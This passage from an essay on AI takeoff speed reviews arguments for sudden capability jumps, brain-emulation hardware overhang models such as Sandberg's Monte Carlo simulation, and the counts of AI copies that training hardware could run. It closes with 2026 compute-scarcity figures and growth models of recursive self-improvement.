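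Some people pointed to AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games by playing against itself, as a jump that had already happened. AI Impacts had not investigated this claim in 2018. It said such a jump would raise its expectations if people had already been trying to get one system to play many games. Otherwise, AlphaZero might have been the first serious attempt to improve on a neglected metric.

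Hanson's opposition to a single decisive insight comes from economics. In Yudkowsky's summary of his view, which Hanson had not confirmed, growth comes from many people around the world making discoveries and reinvesting the proceeds. No one agent supplies more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and human-level AI does not change that. The first AIs would be expensive and do a small part of the world's mental work, then become cheaper and do more of it. Hanson still expected fast change, with the world economy eventually doubling in somewhere between a month and a year.

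Smooth growth in the whole economy is weak evidence about one technology, since a large step in a small part of the economy barely changes the total. The share of past AI progress that came from the few largest ideas would be more relevant. If a handful of ideas account for most of the gains, one more of similar size could cause a jump, but Hanson's view looks much more plausible if the gains come from thousands of small improvements.

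### A more brain-like kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes the most detailed recent case for a missing algorithm in *Foom and doom 1* (2025). He expects that large language models will never become AGI by his standard, which includes being able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. He thinks a different kind of algorithm will reach AGI, and that going from there to superintelligence will take very little work.

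Byrnes bases his argument on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about a hundred million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts in a random state. The genome that specifies the brain is fairly small, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to this design. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not yet found.

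Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the AI-2027 forecast. The transition would take at most about two years, and possibly a single training run. Training a human-level system might need only about one consumer gaming graphics card. Self-improvement could speed up the transition a little, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

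Byrnes doesn't expect a worse version of this algorithm to be useful first, because it would have to compete with language models. They imitate human text, so they become useful early, but he expects them to struggle to go far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and would attract little attention or money until it could do intellectual work that language models couldn't. By then, in his view, it would have overcome nearly every obstacle on the way to superintelligence. AlphaZero likewise needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far past it.

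This gives a definite reason to expect a threshold, and it depends partly on competition from other AI. The new system might improve steadily on its own tests for years while the best available AI was still a language model. But that competition also limits the size of the jump. The best available AI improves enormously within two years if language models are weak when the new system overtakes them, but much less if they are already very capable.

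Byrnes concedes that large, profitable breakthroughs rarely sit undiscovered for long, but he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, and a baseball bat with a new shape that caught on in 2025. A solution can also be simple and still very hard to find. No one has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, yet a proof might be short. These examples show that simple discoveries can come late, but most of them come from fields with far less research spending than AI. The best reply on his behalf may be that few people work on brain-like algorithms compared with AI as a whole.

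Byrnes also answers a Christiano-style objection. AIs can run faster than brains, grow larger and copy themselves, and developers could use these advantages to make up for other weaknesses before AIs reach human level, which would make progress smooth. He replies that smooth progress requires some ingredient that remains slow to improve, and he cannot see what it would be. This is a fair challenge, but nobody has built the algorithm, so his failure to see a bottleneck is only weak evidence that there is none.

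Several readers thought the brain was a strange example of simplicity, since it looks messier than a language model. Another noted that several different network designs now match the transformer, the standard design for language models, but don't substantially exceed it. That reader took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the designs might share a limit because they share an overall approach, and that a very different approach could still exceed it. Another objection was that language models no longer learn only by imitation. Developers also reward them for answers that a computer can check, such as formal mathematical proofs, which doesn't require a human who already knows the answer.

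The first half of Byrnes's argument fails if a system based on a language model founds and runs a large company by itself. The second half fails if a brain-like system spends many years as a moderately useful product. Strong evidence for the second half would be a system trained from scratch on modest hardware that went from obscurity to outperforming language models at most intellectual work within two years.

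### Technologies that start high

When a new technology first appears, some of its features can start high. The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, and it also raised the most joy anyone had got from a roller coaster from zero to some positive amount. Similarly, the first aeroplane was already about 40 feet wide, and it wasn't preceded by a series of flying machines that grew from the width of an atom. Perhaps an important feature of AGI will also start high.

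AI Impacts gives several reasons why AGI might be especially prone to discontinuous progress. AGI would be an unusually new kind of thing, so it could start progress on measures that had none before. Mature AGI would be extremely powerful, so even the minimal working version might be powerful. And AGI might not come in poor but functional versions, just as half a word processor is no use to a writer.

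The main objection, which AI Impacts raises about first-ever entries in general, is that anything important should also move a broader metric with a history. AI Impacts also knows of no general tendency for technologies that become very important to begin with larger jumps. Nuclear weapons began with a large jump, but so did high-temperature superconductors, which have not become nearly as important. Humans also pose a problem for the argument, because if an ideal AGI would be far cleverer than a person, then people are already an example of a lesser general intelligence that works.

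A related idea is that a technology's first key inventions bring larger steps than later refinements. The first aeroplanes to fly more than a few kilometres were a bigger change than a new airliner is today. This would apply to AGI if it begins a new technology, rather than continuing one that people have been improving for decades. If AGI comes from enlarging existing systems, the period of large early steps is already over.

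AI Impacts would reconsider if someone found a technology that started high in an important respect without moving any broader metric. A historical survey showing that valuable technologies usually begin with jumps would also support the argument. A long series of commercially useful but limited general systems would count heavily against the argument for AGI.

### Uneven skills

To replace a person completely, a machine has to be good enough at every part of the job. By the time its weakest skill is adequate, its other skills may be far better than a person's. AI Impacts uses the example of self-driving cars, which may detect bicycles much better than people do long before the cars are safe enough for general use. Bicycle safety could then jump when these cars replace human drivers. Similarly, the first AI to match people at everything might greatly exceed them at most things.

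AI Impacts objected in 2018 that one kind of system often replaces another, so if large jumps are rare, this effect can't often be large. Its later survey weakens the objection. At least two of the ten events with large, robust jumps (the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile) came from one skill improving without visible effect until another became adequate.

A better objection is that machines can help people before they replace them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will not cause a sudden improvement in navigation on the roads. A system that notices bicycles could also warn a human driver. But some advantages are hard to pass on to a person. If a computer can react very quickly but can't steer safely, a human driver can't make use of its reaction speed.

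If the argument is right, we should expect jumps mainly in skills that are useless until the machine can do the whole job. Speed of thought is a plausible example for AI, because a system that needs a person to check each step can work no faster than that person. To test the argument, one could measure each skill separately before and after machines take over a job. If the machine's best skills were already helping human workers, their effect on results should be gradual. The argument is right for that job if a large improvement appears only once no people are left in it.

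### Payoffs and competition with human workers

An ability can improve smoothly while its value jumps. Boats might get a little better every year but suddenly become much more useful when one can reach the next island. Proponents of payoff thresholds suggest that economic value, or the ability to take over the world, could likewise jump as AI gradually improves.

AI Impacts gives an economic reason to expect that a threshold in usefulness won't cause a huge jump in value for money. Suppose guns currently fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 is a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500, but extra speed is otherwise only slightly useful. Manufacturers can earn about a hundred times as much from the faster gun, so they will try to make it even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When they succeed, buyers get a much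 better gun at a much higher price, so value for money doesn't jump hugely. The speed of guns may still jump, because manufacturers had a reason to skip the speeds in between.

So this argument avoids a jump in cost-effectiveness by allowing one in technical performance. Nuclear weapons fit that pattern, since they were far more powerful by weight than earlier explosives but not clearly more cost-effective at first. This is not very reassuring for someone worried about what an AI can do rather than what it costs.

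The argument also has two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, manufacturers can aim at 500 metres a second only if they know the threshold is there. Nobody spends extra to reach a hidden threshold, so the gain comes as a surprise. Second, most of the cost of software is in development, and copies cost little. Even if heavy investment uses up the developer's profit, users may still get a much better product cheaply.

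In the human-competition argument, the threshold is human performance. People do nearly all the world's mental work, so an AI that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better might suddenly become worth using everywhere. This would explain why we should expect a jump from AI in particular, since other technologies do not overtake something so widespread.

But people differ in skill, and AI does not overtake them at every task together. Even for one task, the economic gain begins small:

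saving = the larger of (human cost − AI cost) and zero

If a person does a task for $20 and the cost of using an AI falls from $21 to $19, an employer may move all the work to the AI, but saves only $1 per task. The share of work that machines do can therefore jump without a jump in total output. A jump in output also requires a change such as a large drop in the AI's cost or a skill that becomes usable only once no person is involved in the task.

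AI Impacts would reconsider if humans turned out to differ very little in some mental ability that matters nearly everywhere. AI would then pass the weakest and the strongest workers at almost the same time. The broader argument about payoffs would gain support if metrics close to value, such as cost-effectiveness, turned out to jump often, but it would still need a reason to expect a jump in AI in particular.

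### Copying a brain

The argument for a threshold in emulation builds on Grace's point about stealing a finished design. A copy of a brain may do nothing useful until it is complete, at which point it can do everything the original did.

A small calculation shows how steady progress could stay invisible. Suppose an emulation works only if the software models each of 1,000 features of the brain correctly, and its chance of getting any one of them right is p. The chance that the emulation works is

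p^1,000

If the accuracy for each feature is p = 0.99, the whole has about a 0.004% chance of success. The chance is about 37% at p = 0.999 and about 90% at p = 0.9999, so a small increase in accuracy for each feature turns almost certain failure into probable success.

People often keep most of their abilities after losing some brain tissue to injury, so an emulation with scattered gaps might still partly work. A systematic error could be much worse. If the software slightly overestimated the strength of every excitatory connection, for example, activity might spread through the whole model as it does in a seizure. The all-or-nothing argument is therefore stronger for errors in the model's general rules for how cells work than for missing pieces.

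In the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* thread, Christiano replied to Grace that copying a brain in detail and inferring useful principles from it are two ends of a continuum. As researchers learn more about the brain, they could make emulations cheaper to run, reproduce particular features of human thought, or borrow principles for other AI. They might reach superhuman performance in some areas before an emulation was cheap enough to replace a person. He added that people who try to copy what an animal does normally learn enough in the process to build something that does almost the same thing.

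Christiano nonetheless thought emulation especially likely to bring a big jump if it came first. Imaging and computing might become good enough for an emulation while neuroscience still explained very little. He thought this somewhat unlikely, because growing knowledge of the brain would probably speed up AI before anyone completed an emulation.

Grace accepted the continuum but still expected a jump across much of it, wherever copying well produced a large part of the result. She suggested replacing her single locked store of nanotechnology with many locked boxes. People would have the whole technology once they had opened enough boxes and understood enough nanotechnology to supply the rest. Understanding can therefore reduce how much people have to copy and may give them some useful devices earlier. If the remaining boxes are useful only together, opening the last one still brings a jump.

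How much an emulation project helps AI designers depends on what it learns. For instance, the project has to learn how to infer a synapse's behaviour from its appearance, which could be essential for copying a brain but of little use to an AI designer trying to understand reasoning. A working emulation of even a small brain would be more helpful, because researchers could change one part at a time and see what happened. Christiano's objection is therefore strongest if useful small emulations come well before human ones.

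Emulations of smaller brains also provide intermediate steps toward a human one. One reader in the thread argued that researchers could learn the technique on a brain with a small neocortex, the part of the cortex that is especially large in humans, and then scale it up to a human brain. A mouse emulation might do little useful work, so the value of emulations could still jump when a human one arrived. But anyone tracking the size and accuracy of the emulated brains would have some warning.

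Grace remarked that copying any other animal ability without understanding it might show the same sudden progress, but she couldn't think of another case where anyone tries this. Without precedents, the best tests are emulations of animals. If an incomplete emulation of a fly or a mouse reproduces part of the animal's behaviour, and more of it as the model improves, the all-or-nothing argument is wrong at that scale. If the model does nothing recognisable until a final correction makes it behave normally, the argument is right. Christiano's continuum also leads to a testable prediction that new AI methods should come out of detailed brain maps and recordings well before human emulation works.

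## Models of spare hardware when the last component arrives

The date of the first emulation depends on when the last necessary component arrives. Researchers have tried to estimate how much spare hardware could have accumulated by then, and have asked the same question about human-designed AI.

### Why the order matters for emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning, translation and simulation were unlikely to mature at the same time if they developed fairly independently. If computing power comes last, researchers can scan and model brains but can't afford to run a large emulation. They would probably emulate bigger and bigger animals as computers improved, so people would see human emulation coming. If translation comes last, powerful enough computers already exist when someone learns to turn scans into working models. Researchers could then go from simple animals to humans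 quickly, perhaps in a small project, and society would have little warning.

If microscopes can't resolve enough detail to scan a brain, a new instrument might suddenly remove that obstacle. If they are good enough but too slow, a government or company can buy more of them, and the pace of scanning depends mostly on how much it is willing to spend. Extra money speeds up the neuroscience much less.

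Hardware is the component most likely to be ready before the others, because companies improve computers for games, business and science whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Few people work on the most specialised steps, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or measuring a synapse's function from its image, and Sandberg and Bostrom considered these the hardest to forecast. Slow progress on one such step can also reduce funding and demand for the others. A large stock of unused computers therefore seems more likely than a large stock of unused brain scans.

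### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, attached numbers to this argument. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with different random values for whatever is uncertain. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, choosing the following at random in each:

1. The level of detail an emulation needs. The average is a model of the electrical behaviour within each neuron, and the spread is about one level on the roadmap's eleven-level scale. This determines the computing power required.
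2. The project's budget for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
3. The future price of computing. Sandberg repeatedly drew random samples from historical data and fitted each with an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off.
4. The year in which serious work on scanning and interpretation begins, at some point in the next 30 years.
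5. How long that work takes. Scanning takes about 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The neuroscience has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Hardware is ready when the project's budget can buy enough computing power to run one emulation at normal human speed. The first emulation then arrives at

arrival = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

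For example, if scanning is ready in 2040, hardware in 2055 and neuroscience in 2062, the first emulation arrives in 2062. By then computers have had seven extra years to improve.

In the scenarios where emulation arrives, the median arrival date is 2064, and the middle half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Hardware is the last component to arrive in 56% of these scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of all scenarios, hardware never becomes good enough.

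Sandberg defined "overshoot" as the number of emulations that $1 million can run when the first one arrives. He chose that sum because emulations would start to compete economically with people at roughly that price. If hardware comes last, overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, since the project has to spend between $1 million and $1 billion on a single emulation. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, overshoot can be much larger. The most densely packed half of his scenarios have overshoots below 1,000, but the upper quartile reaches several billion and the top tenth reaches 10^16, or ten billion emulations per dollar.

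Sandberg was unsure how plausible these extreme cases were, and some of the price curves are certainly too optimistic. In the top 5% of them, a dollar buys at least 3 × 10^52 operations per second by 2100. He cites a limit of about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram for a computer that stores each bit in a single atom, so a dollar would have to buy about three billion tonnes of that computer.

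The model also leaves out the cost of electricity. Most scenarios need significantly more power per emulation than a biological brain uses, and some need more than the world's current electricity production. This would matter most when emulation arrives early and hardware is the bottleneck, which is another reason to expect few emulations at first in those cases.

A more basic limitation is that the model gives neuroscience a single arrival date, which assumes that a partial understanding of the brain is useless for emulation. The model therefore can't be used to test that assumption. If understanding arrives gradually instead, people can put the spare hardware to use gradually. Sandberg said that readers should be very skeptical of the predictions, because the model mostly combines his own guesses.

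### Different assumptions about hardware

Earlier versions of the model used computing data collected by the economist William Nordhaus. With these data, the median arrival date is 2059, and hardware comes last in only 32% of successful scenarios, neuroscience in 51% and scanning in 17%. At first sight, this makes a sudden arrival much more likely.

But hardware never becomes good enough in 51% of the Nordhaus scenarios, compared with 20% in the later version. The shares above appear to cover only the scenarios that succeed, since they add up to about 100%. If we include the failures, the share of all scenarios in which hardware either comes last or never arrives is

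later data: 20% + (80% × 56%) ≈ 65%

Nordhaus data: 51% + (49% × 32%) ≈ 67%

Hardware is the main obstacle about equally often with either dataset, but with the Nordhaus data, emulation never happens in many of the scenarios where it arrives late with the other dataset. In both versions, scanning or neuroscience is the last component to arrive in about a third of all scenarios.

Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected to the earlier version's S-shaped curve, in which the cost of computing approaches a permanent floor by about 2040. Hanson could believe that costs would fall more slowly, but found it very implausible that they would soon permanently stop falling while artificial computing was still much more expensive than biological brains. He also thought that a permanent limit on a project's funding implied an end to economic growth.

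Sandberg's version 1.2 includes an alternative without a floor, in which computing power per dollar grows exponentially forever. The median arrival date moves later, to 2115, hardware usually comes last, and overshoots are generally mild. This happens because the exponential follows the slower long-run trend in computing rather than the faster progress after 2000. A steeper exponential would make hardware ready sooner, so the arrival date would depend more on scanning and neuroscience. Hanson's objection is a good reason to doubt that emulation would remain unaffordable forever, but removing the floor doesn't by itself make a hardware overhang more likely.

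### A simple example

Suppose that in some year the hardware for one emulation costs $1 million, but nobody understands the brain well enough to build one. The price of hardware halves every two years, and the missing understanding arrives 20 years later. By then the price has halved ten times, so the number of emulations that $1 million can run is

2^(20/2) = 2^10 = 1,024

Each emulation costs a little under $1,000. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If prices halve every four years instead of every two, $1 million pays for only 32 emulations. If prices halve every two years but the wait is 40 years, $1 million pays for more than a million emulations.

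The project could also use the hardware to run one emulation faster, if it can divide the work among enough processors. At 1,024 times human speed, the emulation would do a year of thinking in about eight and a half hours.

### Software-limited AI

Hans Moravec and several other AI researchers had argued that computers would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades and that software for human-level AI would probably follow within two decades after that. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined what would happen if software were harder to develop than hardware. They used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly produces much more capable AI.

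In the talk summary *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as radically. One explanation is that progress depends on rare insights and experiments that must happen one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

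If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will probably need nearly the largest computer that a project can afford, so hardware growth will limit any intelligence explosion. If software is the bottleneck, there will be a hardware overhang, and the first successful project could immediately run many copies of its AI, or a faster or larger version. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that AI might run at far more than human speed from the start, and reported that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck.

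Shulman and Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect AI to arrive early and take off gradually, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and take off sharply. They found it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth singularity.

This conclusion depends on which date is more uncertain. Suppose we know that hardware will be ready in 2040. If software takes until 2060, AI arrives late and has 20 years of spare hardware. Now suppose we know that software will be ready in 2050. If hardware is ready in 2030, AI arrives in 2050 with 20 years of spare hardware. If hardware takes until 2070, AI arrives in 2070 with none. Late arrival therefore goes with a sharp takeoff when the software date is uncertain, and with a smooth one when the hardware date is uncertain.

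Sandberg's emulation model contains both kinds of uncertainty, and in it emulation tends to arrive earlier when neuroscience or scanning comes last than when hardware is the limit. His version with exponential hardware growth gives an example of a late and fairly smooth arrival, though for emulation rather than human-designed AI.

Another problem is that AI may not have a last component in the way that emulation does. Developers can often make up for a less efficient algorithm by using more hardware. Suppose a system's ability depends on

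effective computation = hardware × efficiency of the algorithm

and human-level AI requires 100 units of effective computation. A project with 20 units of hardware needs an algorithm with an efficiency of 5, while a project with 50 units needs only 2. If a project had much more hardware than it needed, it could have built the same AI earlier with a worse algorithm. In this model there is little unused hardware when human-level AI arrives, unless developers had not realised that spending more on hardware would work.

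The truth is probably in between, because extra hardware can make up for some missing ideas but not all. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that modern chess algorithms need about 100 times less computation than older ones for the same performance, a gain equal to ten years of progress. People found these improvements gradually, as the steady rise in chess ratings shows.

### From training to running

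Even if developers use all their hardware to train an AI, they may be able to run many copies of it afterwards, because learning from a large body of text takes much more computation than writing an answer.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a dense model, every token uses all N of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Running the model takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or about 2N operations per token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. Training takes about 6N operations per token. It includes the same 2N operations, plus roughly another 4N to work out how to change each parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. If the developer spends the same amount of computation on running the model, it can process

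6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

The number of parameters cancels out, so a model can process about three times as many tokens as it trained on, whatever its size. (This leaves out attention, the operations that relate each token to earlier ones, which become expensive for long texts.)

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens over 90 days. Training takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, enough for the trained model to process 30 trillion tokens. A copy that generates 35 tokens a second would produce about 272 million in 90 days. The training hardware could therefore run around 110,000 copies for the next 90 days, if the copies only generated text.

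The copies also have to read. Epoch AI uses 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output as a typical request, and 25,000 for every 1,000 in some programming work. The same hardware could run about 12,000 copies at the first ratio and 4,200 at the second. The number would fall further because chips are idle part of the time while data arrives from memory, especially when a model is writing. Still, thousands of copies of a human-level AI would be a large research group. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

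AI Impacts also distinguishes training one system from searching for a design worth training. The search may need even more computation than training, since researchers have to try many designs. If so, a successful project would have enough hardware to train the new design quickly, possibly several times, and then run very many copies.

### Can copying start a jump?

AI Impacts' main objection is that nearly all products, especially software, are expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce. If copying caused jumps by itself, we would see them constantly. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of people can install it at once, but they already have slightly worse ones, so each computer improves only a little. Some people don't bother to switch.

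The same applies to AI if a slightly worse model already exists. Suppose a developer is running 10,000 copies of last year's model, and a new model does 5% more useful work per copy on the same hardware. The developer can switch all 10,000 copies in a day, but total output increases by only 5%. If no earlier model could do the work at all, output goes from nothing to the work of 10,000 copies. Copying makes the absolute gain much bigger, but output jumps relative to its earlier level only if the new model is much better than the previous one.

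AI Impacts thinks the same reply works against the argument from training costs, although it thinks it is more likely to have missed a stronger version of that argument. One possible version is that training happens in large batches. If a developer trains a new model only every two years, each model might be much better than the last, and copying could spread two years of progress to every customer almost immediately. This would feel sudden to customers, but it would still be on trend if earlier models had arrived at similar intervals with similar improvements.

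The objection is weaker for emulation, because a slightly worse version might not work at all. In that case, the 1,024 emulations in the earlier example would have no working predecessors, unless human-designed AI was already doing much of the same work.

### Overhangs in other technologies

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress to see whether overhangs usually lead to rapid progress. He wanted cases where something external, such as a war or a ban, had paused a technology while an important input kept improving. If overhangs work as many people expect, progress should then have been very fast until the technology returned to its old trend. He found no good examples of this pattern.

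The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other things, and apart from a new record in 1947 there was little progress until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The first record-breaking jet car appeared in 1963, and the record then rose extremely quickly for two years, but it didn't quite catch up with the earlier trend before progress paused again. Few people were spending much money on the record, which might explain why nobody had used a jet engine sooner.

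Heninger asked whether a temporary ban on AI progress would create an overhang, and some of his explanations apply only to bans. For example, governments often extend temporary bans, and investors and skilled workers may leave the field. A ban on AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, so the chips would improve more slowly. We can learn little from these explanations about what happens when a field pauses because one necessary part is very difficult.

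His best example of that kind of pause is optical fibre. The capacity of fibre links rose steadily through several generations of design, most of which needed one major change. The fourth generation took longer because it needed three changes to work together, but capacity then grew faster and returned to its old trend. This looks like a real last-component effect, but by AI Impacts' measure a return to trend is not a discontinuity. Emulation would have no earlier trend to return to, so progress after a similar delay could look much more like a jump.

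A search for pauses could also miss technologies that begin with an overhang. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which went from an obscure technical standard to a household name very quickly because many homes and offices already had computers connected to modems or networks. The example shows that existing hardware can make a new kind of software spread fast. But people were already using those connections for email and online services, so the Web may not have been far ahead of earlier software.

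### Is AI hardware idle or scarce?

In late 2025, many people worried that technology companies were building more AI hardware than anyone would need. By April 2026, leading AI developers feared they had bought too little hardware, Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models had started reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowances faster at busy times.

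Prices also suggest that AI chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first part of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another, which it probably would not have done if plenty of chips were idle elsewhere.

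The shortage may get worse. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models of a given size grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, while demand for tokens grows by a factor of about 10. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year. The demand figure is uncertain, partly because nobody knows how much of the growth comes from small, cheap models. Epoch AI also found that existing chips could probably process all the tokens people were using, even with a trillion-parameter model, as long as the requests weren't too long. The shortage was therefore a shortage at the prices developers were paying.

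AI developers already know how to use more hardware, and Epoch AI describes growth in computing power as the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier. This is evidence against a large hardware overhang for the systems being built now. Their development looks much more like Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case than their software-limited one. If the next generation of models needs more computation than the last, the first copies should be expensive and limited in number.

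Chips already in use can still form an overhang, as long as someone can divert them to a better use. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI hardware at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used about 10% to 15%. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller models and systems that choose which posts and advertisements to show people. A developer with a far more valuable AI could outbid the current users for these chips.

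Renting all the AI hardware in the world would have increased OpenAI's computing power by a factor of about seven to ten. That is a large overhang, but much smaller than the extreme ones in Sandberg's model, and it shrinks as leading developers take a bigger share of the hardware. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and increase theirs a third faster than the world as a whole. After five years they have about 80%, so taking over the rest would give them only 25% more.

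A much more efficient algorithm would have a larger effect, because a supply of chips too small for current algorithms could be more than enough for it. In late 2025 the world's working AI chips had roughly the computing power of 16 million Nvidia H100s. If Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could be trained on about one gaming graphics card, there was already enough hardware to train millions of them. The current chip shortage is not evidence against this, because it reflects how much computing power existing models use.

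AI developers are paying for a rapid expansion of computing hardware that emulation researchers can't yet use to emulate a human brain. If scanning and translation take decades more, some of that investment will have made the first emulations cheaper. But emulations would have to compete with AI for chips, so the number that ran would depend on how useful they were compared with the best AI of the time.

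## Models of increasing returns: self-improvement and growing populations of copies

The amount of spare hardware determines how many copies of a new system can run at first. If those copies work on AI research, self-improvement feedback could speed up progress without further human help.

### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, which could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". According to IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Good was thinking more about how an explosion would begin than about what would follow.

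Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a machine takes one month to design a better successor, the successor takes two months to design the next, and that one takes four. The machines keep improving without human help, but progress slows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that even if AI fully automates AI research, progress may not accelerate if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

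In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the two opposing forces into a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first people supply nearly all the effort, but the system can supply more as it becomes more capable. If the system does all the work, its intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant, linearly when recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and faster than exponentially when recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

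Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is hard to apply because intelligence has no natural unit. Growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale, so recalcitrance can be constant on the first and rising on the second. The ratio is therefore useful mainly as a reminder to consider both quantities.

AI Impacts had a more general doubt, which was that positive feedback loops are common but very few go fast enough and far enough to dominate what happens in the world. It said in 2018 that it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. Several researchers have since built such models.

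### The growth model

Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling S lets the same hardware do twice as much research. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of S = constant × R^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate here is proportional, such as a percentage per year. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.6, they make progress only about 52% faster, for example because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β = 0.5, the same researchers make progress about 29% more slowly after software has doubled.

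Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Better software then means proportionally more research effort, so R is proportional to S and

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β. Growth speeds up if r is greater than 1, is exponential if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is less than 1.

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r = 1.2. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long. If the first takes six months, the total time for all of them is

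6 months × (1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + …) ≈ 6 months × 15 = 90 months

In this model, software becomes infinitely good after about seven and a half years. The first ten doublings, which improve it about a thousandfold, take half of that time. The next ten take half as long as the first ten. In reality, software would approach some physical limit and progress would slow.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The first ten doublings now take about ten years, and the eleventh takes two years.

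Growth can also be fast while it is slowing. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought give an example in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month. They set λ to 1 for simplicity. With r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With r = 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

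None of these examples contains a jump. In the first, each doubling is only 7% quicker than the one before, and anyone who measured the first few could see them getting shorter. An intelligence explosion can therefore happen without a hidden threshold or a decisive insight. When r = 3, though, all the doublings together take less than three months. If a developer releases a new model twice a year, its customers might then see one ordinary model followed by a vastly better one.

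### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research by comparing progress with the human effort behind it. If the total research ever done in a field doubles, and the efficiency of its algorithms doubles 1.4 times over the same period, r is 1.4. Forethought collected estimates of this kind, mostly from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
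| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to current AI, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

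Eth and Davidson then adjusted for gains that these figures miss. For instance, developers can improve a finished model by giving it better tools, and better software creates new abilities as well as reducing the computing power needed for old ones. They thought each of these could double r, which led them to a best guess of 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is held constant, because the historical gains came while researchers had growing computing power for experiments.

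That range includes both fading and explosive growth. The adjustments are as large as the differences the estimates are supposed to settle, so someone with slightly different judgement could easily get a range mostly above 1 or mostly below it. The calculation still makes a software explosion plausible, which is more than AI Impacts found in 2018.

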